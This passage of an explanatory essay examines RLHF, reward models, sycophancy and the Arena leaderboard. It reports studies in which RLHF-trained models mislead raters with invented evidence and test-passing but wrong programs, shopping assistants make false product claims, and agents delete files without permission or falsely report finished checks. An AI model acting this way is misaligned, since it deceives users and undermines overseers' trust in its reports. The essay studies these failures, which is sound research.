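The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in r into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

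P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have the same score r, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's r is higher by 1.1, it is 75%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences in r, so adding 5 to every answer's r doesn't change them. The model can therefore rank the answers to a prompt without showing whether any of them is good.

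In the third step, developers look for the policy that maximises

average r − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the KL divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because, without it, training might lead the policy to strange answers that score well only through errors in the reward model.

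### Score, approval and informed approval

Suppose Gus tells an AI system that his savings, at 5% interest a year, will double in ten years, and asks how to plan around that. In fact they will grow by about 63%. We can measure the quality of an answer in three ways:

- The score is the reward model's output, which we can convert into a predicted share of raters who would approve.
- Rater approval is the share who do approve under ordinary conditions, with perhaps a minute for each answer.
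- Informed approval is an informed verdict, the share of the same raters who would approve if they had an hour and a calculator.

Here are three possible answers, with invented figures:

| Answer | Score | Rater approval | Informed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and accurate: "They'll grow by about 63%" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Flattering and wrong: praises Gus's foresight and agrees with him | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
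| Degenerate: the words "helpful and thorough" forty times | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If the developer's target is rater approval, training that moves the policy from the first answer to the second is an improvement, because approval rises as much as the score. Moving it from the first answer to the third is gaming, because the score rises by 0.35 while approval falls by 0.50. If the target is informed approval, both moves are gaming. If the target is only a high score, both are improvements, though it is hard to imagine a developer wanting that.

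This all applies even if the policy doesn't want a high score. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the causal test depends only on what happened to the target when the score went up.

We can split each rise in the score into three parts:

rise in score = rise in informed approval + rise in (approval − informed approval) + rise in (score − approval)

For the flattering answer, this is 0.15 = −0.50 + 0.65 + 0. For the string, it is 0.35 = −0.75 + 0.25 + 0.85. The string's score comes mostly from the reward model's errors, so the developer can show the string to raters and refit the model, which should lower the score to about 0.10. Refitting doesn't help with the flattering answer, because the reward model already predicted correctly how many raters would approve of it.

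### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces flattering answers, which win approval without deserving it. They used two small models, now several generations old, and two tasks with known answers. In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a hard puzzle.

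Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Nobody knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the passages. One was trained on general preferences between chatbot answers, the other on people's judgments of arguments in this task. They had too few ratings of the programs to fit a model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because the students tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

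| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three models. If the target is approval, RLHF improved all three, but if the target is correctness, it mostly taught them to game their raters. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

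Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passages, training rewarded the right choice regardless of the argument for it, so the arguments were often unconvincing and raters marked themselves unsure. A developer targeting approval would have to call this run a disappointment, even though the answers were more often right.

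For the passages, three to five people who read without a time limit decided the "right" answer. So what Wen and colleagues call correctness is close to an informed verdict, though it came from people other than the raters.

### Was it the raters or the set-up?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the code cut the passages short during training, leaving too little information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and could only reward arguments that sounded good. The policy couldn't learn to answer correctly either, and when Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

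They then reran one of the three experiments, the one with passages and the general reward model. They supplied the whole passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned very little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't improve, while the choice of model seems to have contributed to the earlier fall in accuracy.

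I think the 2024 result therefore still holds for those raters, who did accept more wrong answers, but isn't good evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problems. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* accepts the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and says this has already happened in products that learned from their users' feedback.

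### How a preference for agreement grows in training

Later work has mostly studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in the raters reaches the policy. In the ideal case, training with the penalty gives each answer a new probability in proportion to

old probability × e^(r/τ)

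Suppose that before training the policy agrees with Gus 20% of the time and corrects him 80% of the time, and that 75% of raters prefer agreement. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the r for agreement is then 1.1 higher than the r for correction. With τ = 1, training triples the odds of agreement over correction, so the policy agrees 43% of the time. With τ = 0.5, a weaker penalty, it agrees 69% of the time. But if the policy had initially agreed with him only once in a thousand times, it would still do so less than 1% of the time, so a small bias in the raters does the most damage where the model was already undecided.

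Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with a correction and still have a lower average r. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with one correction. They prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so silly that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Each of the nine then has an r 0.41 higher than the correction's, and the tenth has an r 4.6 lower, so the average for the ten is slightly below the correction's r.

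Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. For these prompts, when they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, the pick was sycophantic more often as the number of answers increased. For the other prompts, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer.

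Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, as ChatGPT's users do when they press thumbs-up.

Users seem to like sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than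 those who chose another system to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

However, a sycophantic adviser that knows a lot may still be better than no adviser. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to a measurably sycophantic model made people more accurate, on average, on questions with a right answer. The model also brought people's choices closer together, but less so when it was made more sycophantic.

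### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring informed approval in *RLHS*. They trained shopping assistants that could see features of several products, including some hidden from the customer. One assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings that took into account a separate model's simulation of what would happen after the purchase. This second assistant couldn't raise its ratings by making false promises about the product, because the simulation didn't depend on what it had said.

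Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and gave each a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The participants talked to one of the assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5. Afterwards, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Assistant learned from | First rating | Second rating | Share who regretted the purchase |
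|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The participants' first ratings of the two assistants were about equal. Someone whose target was immediate approval would have no reason to replace the first assistant, even though it sometimes falsely claimed that a television had 8K resolution. The difference appeared in the second ratings. Because the same people gave these ratings by their own standards, they avoid the usual objection that "informed" approval is really the approval of someone else with better taste.

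The method works because the first rating lacked a single fact, whether the product met the requirement, and that fact was easy to supply. Simulating the outcome of advice about a marriage or a career would be harder, since the outcome might take ten years to become clear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

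OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

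Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific test for. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

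The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

If OpenAI's target had been approval, the update would have been a success, at least on the evidence from before the launch. The thumbs-up were presumably sincere, so nobody had broken the procedure either. OpenAI must therefore have judged the update by another standard, and its accounts contain several.

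The first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a kind of approval, but users give it after living with the answers for a while, like the second rating in the shopping study. By this standard, the thumbs-up was a poor estimate of what users would say later.

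The longer account, published on 2 May, cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. OpenAI had written down this standard of purpose before the update, so it can't have invented it to explain the failure. The account also mentions mental health and emotional over-reliance. These targets are independent of ratings, because a user's health can get worse while her ratings go up.

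Long-term user satisfaction and the Model Spec both gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw the April update, but the two standards needn't always agree. If users had gone on enjoying the flattery for years and never regretted it, the Model Spec would still have given OpenAI a reason to withdraw the update, but long-term satisfaction would not. OpenAI calls user feedback critical but says it is the company's responsibility "to interpret that feedback correctly", so it seems to treat feedback as evidence of something else and to put its own judgment first.

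### Raters who disagree for good reasons

Some disagreements between raters would remain even if they all had unlimited information and time. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2024) gives the example of a rater who has to decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may know it as a wartime slur. The question doesn't say which reading to use, so both answers are reasonable.

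Developers often combine such ratings into one "gold label" for each item, usually by majority vote. They then use the labels to check AI judges, which are language models that rate other models' answers in place of people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking judges this way can lead developers to choose the wrong one.

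One reason is that forcing raters to pick a single answer hides what they think. Suppose ten people rate two comments, and for each comment four say "derogatory" and six say "not derogatory". For the first comment, all ten think either answer would be reasonable. For the second, each thinks only their own answer is. If a website wants to block any comment that at least half of its raters think could reasonably count as derogatory, it should block the first and allow the second, where only four think so. But the votes are the same for both comments. To distinguish them, the website would have to ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set.

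The researchers tested this with five commercial models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The dataset recorded only one answer per rater for each comment, so they had to assume how often a rater who hadn't chosen "toxic" would have accepted it as reasonable. When they assumed a rate of up to 20%, the usual method picked the best judge. At 30%, it picked a judge that made the same decision as the raters on 55% of comments, while another judge matched them on 84%. Nobody knows whether 30% is the right figure.

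Rater approval therefore becomes a single number only when somebody decides how to combine the ratings, and the same is true of informed approval. Guerdan and colleagues define a rater's "stable" response set as the answers she would consistently accept if she did the task carefully. This removes her slips but leaves her real disagreements with other raters. In the "Cheesehead" example, the American and Dutch raters might each keep giving their own answer, and a reward model that learned only the majority's view would count one of their answers as a mistake.

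### AI judges that miss what matters

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about AI judges. It looked at judges of software documentation, such as summaries of code. The usual comparison measures how often a judge agrees with the pooled label of several people, but how often individual people agree with one another. This can make the judge seem as good as a person, or better, because a pooled label is easier to match, since individual quirks tend to cancel out. When the study compared people and judges on equal terms, people did better overall on all three of its benchmarks.

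Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims to test whether the judges responded correctly. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the meaning, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into "improves performance in all basins", so the verdict should have changed. Human annotators decided which way each change in meaning should move the verdict.

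At a comparable level of stability, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits to wording, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits to meaning. Consistent verdicts can therefore hide a failure to detect changes in meaning. The judges were also worse at detecting increases in a claim's confidence than increases in its scope. If they supply the reward in training, a policy could learn to sound surer than its evidence allows without losing any score.

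Human ratings have a related weakness. Chen and colleagues fitted a simple model that used only surface features of two answers, such as their length, and it predicted 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of comparisons, where guessing would get about half. This doesn't prove that people vote for length, since longer answers may well be better. But a policy that learned to produce these features could win many of the votes without changing the substance of its answers.

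### Changing the target

One response is to keep approval as the target but change whose approval counts, or when. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an early version in *Approval-directed agents* (2014). His agent would take whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. The overseer doesn't have to do this thinking for every action, because the agent estimates what the rating would be.

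Christiano's target is an informed verdict, the one an overseer would reach after long reflection. This would deal with Gus's flattering answer, because anyone who reflected on it would eventually do the sum. It might not deal with an invented statistic, which an overseer could ponder for a month without discovering that it was false, unless he could also look things up. Nobody observes the verdict, so the agent has to work from an estimate, which brings back a gap between score and target. A policy could still produce answers that the estimate wrongly rates highly, like the degenerate string.

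Another approach is to improve the conditions under which raters actually work. A second model can point out flaws in an answer, suggest tests for a program or break a task into smaller parts that a person can check. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that each will expose the other's misleading arguments. The evidence on debate is mixed. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text, while Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues complain that few studies of such aids test them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

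Aids like these help raters in the same way that a week and a library helped the essay prize judges, and they have the same limit. If approval is still the target, even a misleading critique counts as an improvement when it persuades the assisted raters.

A third option is to replace people's preferences with written principles and have an AI judge apply them. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this, because they trace sycophancy to what raters prefer rather than to mistakes in modelling those preferences. I think the main advantage of principles, which Hart's cricket scorer helps to explain, is that people can identify the judge's mistakes. If the judge misapplies the principle "don't agree with false claims", anyone can point to the principle and say so, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up because she likes an answer can't be mistaken about whether she likes it.

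However, using an AI judge doesn't by itself improve the target. In the shopping study, a language model played the customers whose ratings trained both assistants. One assistant still learned to mislead people, because the model rated how satisfied a customer would be right after the conversation. Asking it to rate how customers felt after the purchase instead helped.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a narrower correction, subtracting a penalty from r whenever the policy agrees with a false belief. In Gus's case, a penalty of 1.1 would cancel the raters' bias and keep the policy's rate of agreement at 20%. They prove that, of all the ways to stop training from making the policy more sycophantic, this one changes the resulting policy least, though they haven't trained a model with it. The developer has to know which beliefs are false, so the penalty depends on the truth rather than on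 anyone's approval.

### Is approval the only target available?

There is a good case that developers have no better target than approval, because every alternative on offer seems to depend on it. Informed approval is what raters would say under better conditions, but developers can estimate it only from what some raters say under somewhat better conditions. If developers use written principles instead, people still have to write and approve them. And for many requests, there may be nothing to get right beyond what people approve of. If Gus asks for a toast for his sister's wedding, a good toast is more or less one that he and the guests like.

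It is also uncomfortable for a company to overrule its users. Over half of the adults who tried three chatbots preferred the flattering one. Google's dispute with publishers shows that a company's view of what its users need can also serve the company's own interests. It would be reasonable to ask OpenAI to let people choose how much flattery they want, and OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

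However, the argument shows just that approval is often the only measure available, which doesn't make it the target. A lender may have nothing but a credit score to go on and still want to be repaid. Sometimes there are also measures other than approval. Programs can be tested and arithmetic can be checked, and Liu and colleagues list training on such checkable rewards among the recent extensions of RLHF.

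Users often withdraw their approval, but the argument also treats it as a settled fact about what they want. The shoppers who rated their assistant 3.74 rated it 2.65 after learning what they had bought. Respecting their wishes surely means giving some weight to the second rating. Gus would presumably take back his thumbs-up if he planned his retirement expecting his savings to double and they didn't.

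Approval becomes worse evidence that an answer is good as training relies on it more heavily. When raters judge ordinary answers, most of the ones they like may well be good. Training then searches for the answers they like most, and it will find any that they would like much less if they knew more.

The wedding toast and the savings plan probably need different targets. A developer can often tell which target she has by asking whether she would mind if approval rose while informed approval fell. Her instructions to the raters are also a clue. Wen and colleagues paid raters $3 for each correct judgment of an answer about a passage and $1.50 for each incorrect one, which would make no sense if whatever the raters said were correct.

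## Public votes as the measure of an AI model

Arena is a website where the public compares AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models whose names she can't see, and votes for the one she prefers. The site has no answer key and doesn't pay anyone for a correct judgment. Because its ranking is built from these votes, it measures popularity, and a developer seems to have no way to be popular without deserving it.

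The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. By June 2026, visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena was by then earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. In October, investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

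### From votes to a ranking

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the original method in *Chatbot Arena*. They ask visitors to compare answers because getting thousands of strangers to apply the same marking scheme would be hard. Visitors can also vote for a tie or for "both are bad".

The Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models, then turns the votes into a score for each model. A gap of 100 points means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The formula accounts for opponents' strength, so a model can't get a high score just by beating weak ones.

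A model's true score is the one it would get if Arena could collect unlimited votes from its visitors. This is a constituted target, because the visitors' preferences determine it. The published score is an estimate from the votes so far, so Arena reports a margin of error and ranks one model above another only if their ranges don't overlap. If one model has 1,300 points, give or take 10, and another has 1,292, give or take 8, they share a rank.

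Arena therefore has both an estimate and a quantity being estimated, like the university that forecast its students' averages, and a developer can raise the estimate without raising the quantity.

### Insincere votes

A vote is supposed to mean the visitor preferred that answer. If an employee of an AI company recognises the company's model by its style and votes for it without reading the other answer, her vote is a false input, like a dishonest LIBOR submission. An admirer of the company who recognises the model and sincerely prefers its answer hasn't lied, but she has defeated the purpose of hiding the names. Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that mention a model or its developer, which suggests they want votes to be blind as well as sincere.

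Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that changing fewer than 1% of the votes in a set of Arena data could put a different model first. The changes had to be carefully chosen, since random ones hardly affected the ranking. Putting one model above another by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes, on average. These results show that such rankings are fragile, but they don't show that anyone has manipulated one.

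Chiang and colleagues propose comparing each visitor's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs of models. As with Clarivate's checks on journals, an odd pattern doesn't prove bad faith, because some people have unusual tastes.

False votes are gaming even if votes define quality. They raise a model's published score, but visitors don't like its answers any better.

### Publishing the best of 27

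*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to bias the estimate even when the votes are sincere. Arena had let some developers test many unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. The paper draws on records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

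Suppose all 27 versions have a true score of 1,200 and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1,220. If Meta publishes that score, it gains 20 points by luck, even though every visitor voted honestly.

Suppose that the versions' true scores also vary, again with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will then be about 28 points above the average, and about half of that gap will come from a higher true score. Visitors like the chosen version more than a typical one, so by the causal test about 14 of the points are an improvement and the rest are gaming.

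LMArena, which runs the site, argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that helping developers find their best model is a good thing, and that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.6% instead of 50%. LMArena also objected that a much larger figure, over 100 points, came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily.

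That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, though 11 points can decide the order of two closely matched models. LMArena's reply is weaker on another of the paper's findings, that the same model can get different scores if a developer enters it twice. It pointed out that two such scores, 1,069 and 1,054, had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by entering many versions and publishing the highest score.

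The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was fair. Singh and colleagues say it followed an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models. But publishing a lucky score overstates a model's popularity whether or not the rules allow it.

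Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit each developer to a small number of private versions, perhaps three at a time. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena instead promised to mark the score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. New votes help because the developer chose the version before anyone cast them, so luck in those votes can't have influenced the choice.

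### Answers that please visitors

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, called the private testing "a classic example of gaming a leaderboard". He added that answers with bulleted lists or of a particular length tend to do better, though this may have little to do with the model's quality. These complaints are separate, because publishing the luckiest of 27 scores overstates how much people like a model, while adding bulleted lists may make them like it more.

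Developers can learn such preferences from Arena's own data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. The researchers also raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that people would vote differently. Even if people would, Singh and colleagues would call this overfitting to Arena at the expense of "general model quality", a criticism that makes sense only if quality is something other than winning votes.

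Llama 4 drew both kinds of complaint. When Meta released its Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score near the top of the ranking. The announcement said that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, but this wasn't the version people could download. Singh and colleagues note that Arena didn't guarantee that the two versions would match.

If votes define quality, the experimental version was an excellent model, and anyone who objects to its chatty style needs another standard, such as accuracy. But visitors hadn't voted on the downloadable version. Anyone who took the score as a measure of that version misjudged how much people would like it, so using the score to promote it was gaming even if the target was what people prefer.

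Arena's operator responded to complaints about style by introducing style control, which adds differences in length and formatting, such as the number of headings and lists, to the Bradley–Terry formula. The adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. For example, a model that leads a rival by 70 points wins 60% of the votes. If the formula attributes 40 of those points to the model's longer answers, its adjusted lead is 30 points, and it should win only about 54% of the votes against equally long answers.

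If only visitors' preferences mattered, there would be no reason to discount the part that comes from formatting. However, discounting it can also take away points that a model deserves for covering more.

In *Factuality in the Arena* (2026), the company says that rewarding style isn't wrong, because a chat model has to communicate well. It worries more that a stylish answer will hide errors. In July 2026 it therefore introduced an optional ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. An automated system finds the claims in each answer that it can check on the web and estimates how likely each one is to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood wins on accuracy. If only one answer contains such claims, that answer ties if they are true on the whole and loses if they are false on the whole.

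Most of the models visitors liked best scored lower as accuracy counted for more. Across all models, preference and accuracy were only weakly positively correlated, so a developer could make its answers more popular while making them less accurate.

### Stricter judges

People often complain that an AI model has got worse. Sometimes it has, because developers update models without changing their names. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether the people judging had changed instead.

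Chen and colleagues took 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases that the developer had promised not to alter or models whose weights anyone could download. They then compared votes on the same pair of models at different times. The table gives the average change per month, in percentage points.

| Outcome for the same pair of models | Whole period | January to August 2024 |
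|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of the wins | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Visitors voted "both are bad" 17.1% of the time over the whole period, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the "both are bad" share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

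Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, because it also appears in easy, single-question conversations in English (1.30 points a month). As far as the data can show, changes to the website or to how developers ran the models don't explain it either. Newcomers alone can't explain it, because votes from the same internet address became stricter over time, although people who arrived later were also stricter from their first vote.

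The relative order of the models was stable. From the start of 2024 to the end of the data, the stronger model of a pair won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner. An unchanged model can still drop down the ranking when better ones join, but the fall the study found was in how often people thought either answer was good enough.

If a developer defines quality as the share of people who find an answer acceptable, an unchanged model gets worse when people get stricter. It is as if a league changed its formula for points without announcing it. The decline doesn't show that the developer damaged the model or that earlier users were fooled.

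Visitors may have been fooled a little in the early votes, though. In the study's account, a visitor rejects both answers when even the better one falls below her threshold. More rejections could mean that thresholds have risen, in which case the early and late votes reflect different standards and neither needs correcting. They could also mean that visitors now look harder and notice more flaws, in which case the late votes are closer to an informed verdict and some of the early approval was a mistake. The votes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

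A developer can still find out whether its own model has changed by comparing it with a control group of other fixed models that people judged in the same months. Chen and colleagues did this for 18 models. Seventeen seemed to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After they subtracted the trend in votes on other models, the average rise was only 0.19 points a month.

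The same drift could affect reward models. Developers who combine 2023 and 2024 judgments of what is acceptable may be training a model on two different standards.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people became stricter because AI improved and they got used to better answers. This is plausible, but the models on Arena improved so steadily that the data can't separate the effect of that improvement from the effects of other changes over the same months. The data also end in August 2024, so standards may have risen faster or slower since then.

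### Does Arena want more than preference?

Votes are a particularly poor guide to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as editing files, because a user may see only the agent's own report of what it did. In October 2026, Arena (2026) introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions with agents. A Chinese news report, *Arena's valuation nearly doubles in ten months to $3.1 billion* (ITHome, 2026), lists three things it looks for:

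- actions that the user didn't ask for;
- statements or facts that the model attributes to the wrong source;
- false claims to have finished a task, which Arena calls "deceptive completion".

Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had never made.

Suppose an agent tells Hana that her program passed all its tests, when the agent never ran them. She is pleased and gives the agent a high rating. If her approval is the target, the false report was an improvement. The index counts the report as a failure because the agent didn't run the tests, which is true whether or not she approves.

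This looks like an admission that preference was never the whole target, but Arena could reply that it offers several measures for different purposes. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows that in November "Alignment" was a separate category alongside others such as "Coding" and "Tool Use", and the ranking by votes still measures what visitors prefer.

Arena could also say that the index estimates what users would prefer if they knew what the agent had done. This works for deceptive completion, because Hana would surely withdraw her rating if she found out about the tests. It works less well for unauthorised actions. If an agent deletes an old folder without asking, Hana might be glad to be rid of it even after learning what the agent did, although she hadn't authorised the deletion.

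The company's own statements suggest a target broader than user approval, which doesn't establish whether an agent is safe. According to ITHome, the company's funding announcement said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use and behaves as people expect.

Even in 2024, there were signs that the target was broader than visitors' preferences. Chiang and colleagues presented the site as a way to measure human preference, but they also compared visitors' votes with experts' judgments and cited the good agreement as a reason to trust the ranking. The experts' judgments would have been irrelevant if they had only wanted to know what visitors preferred.
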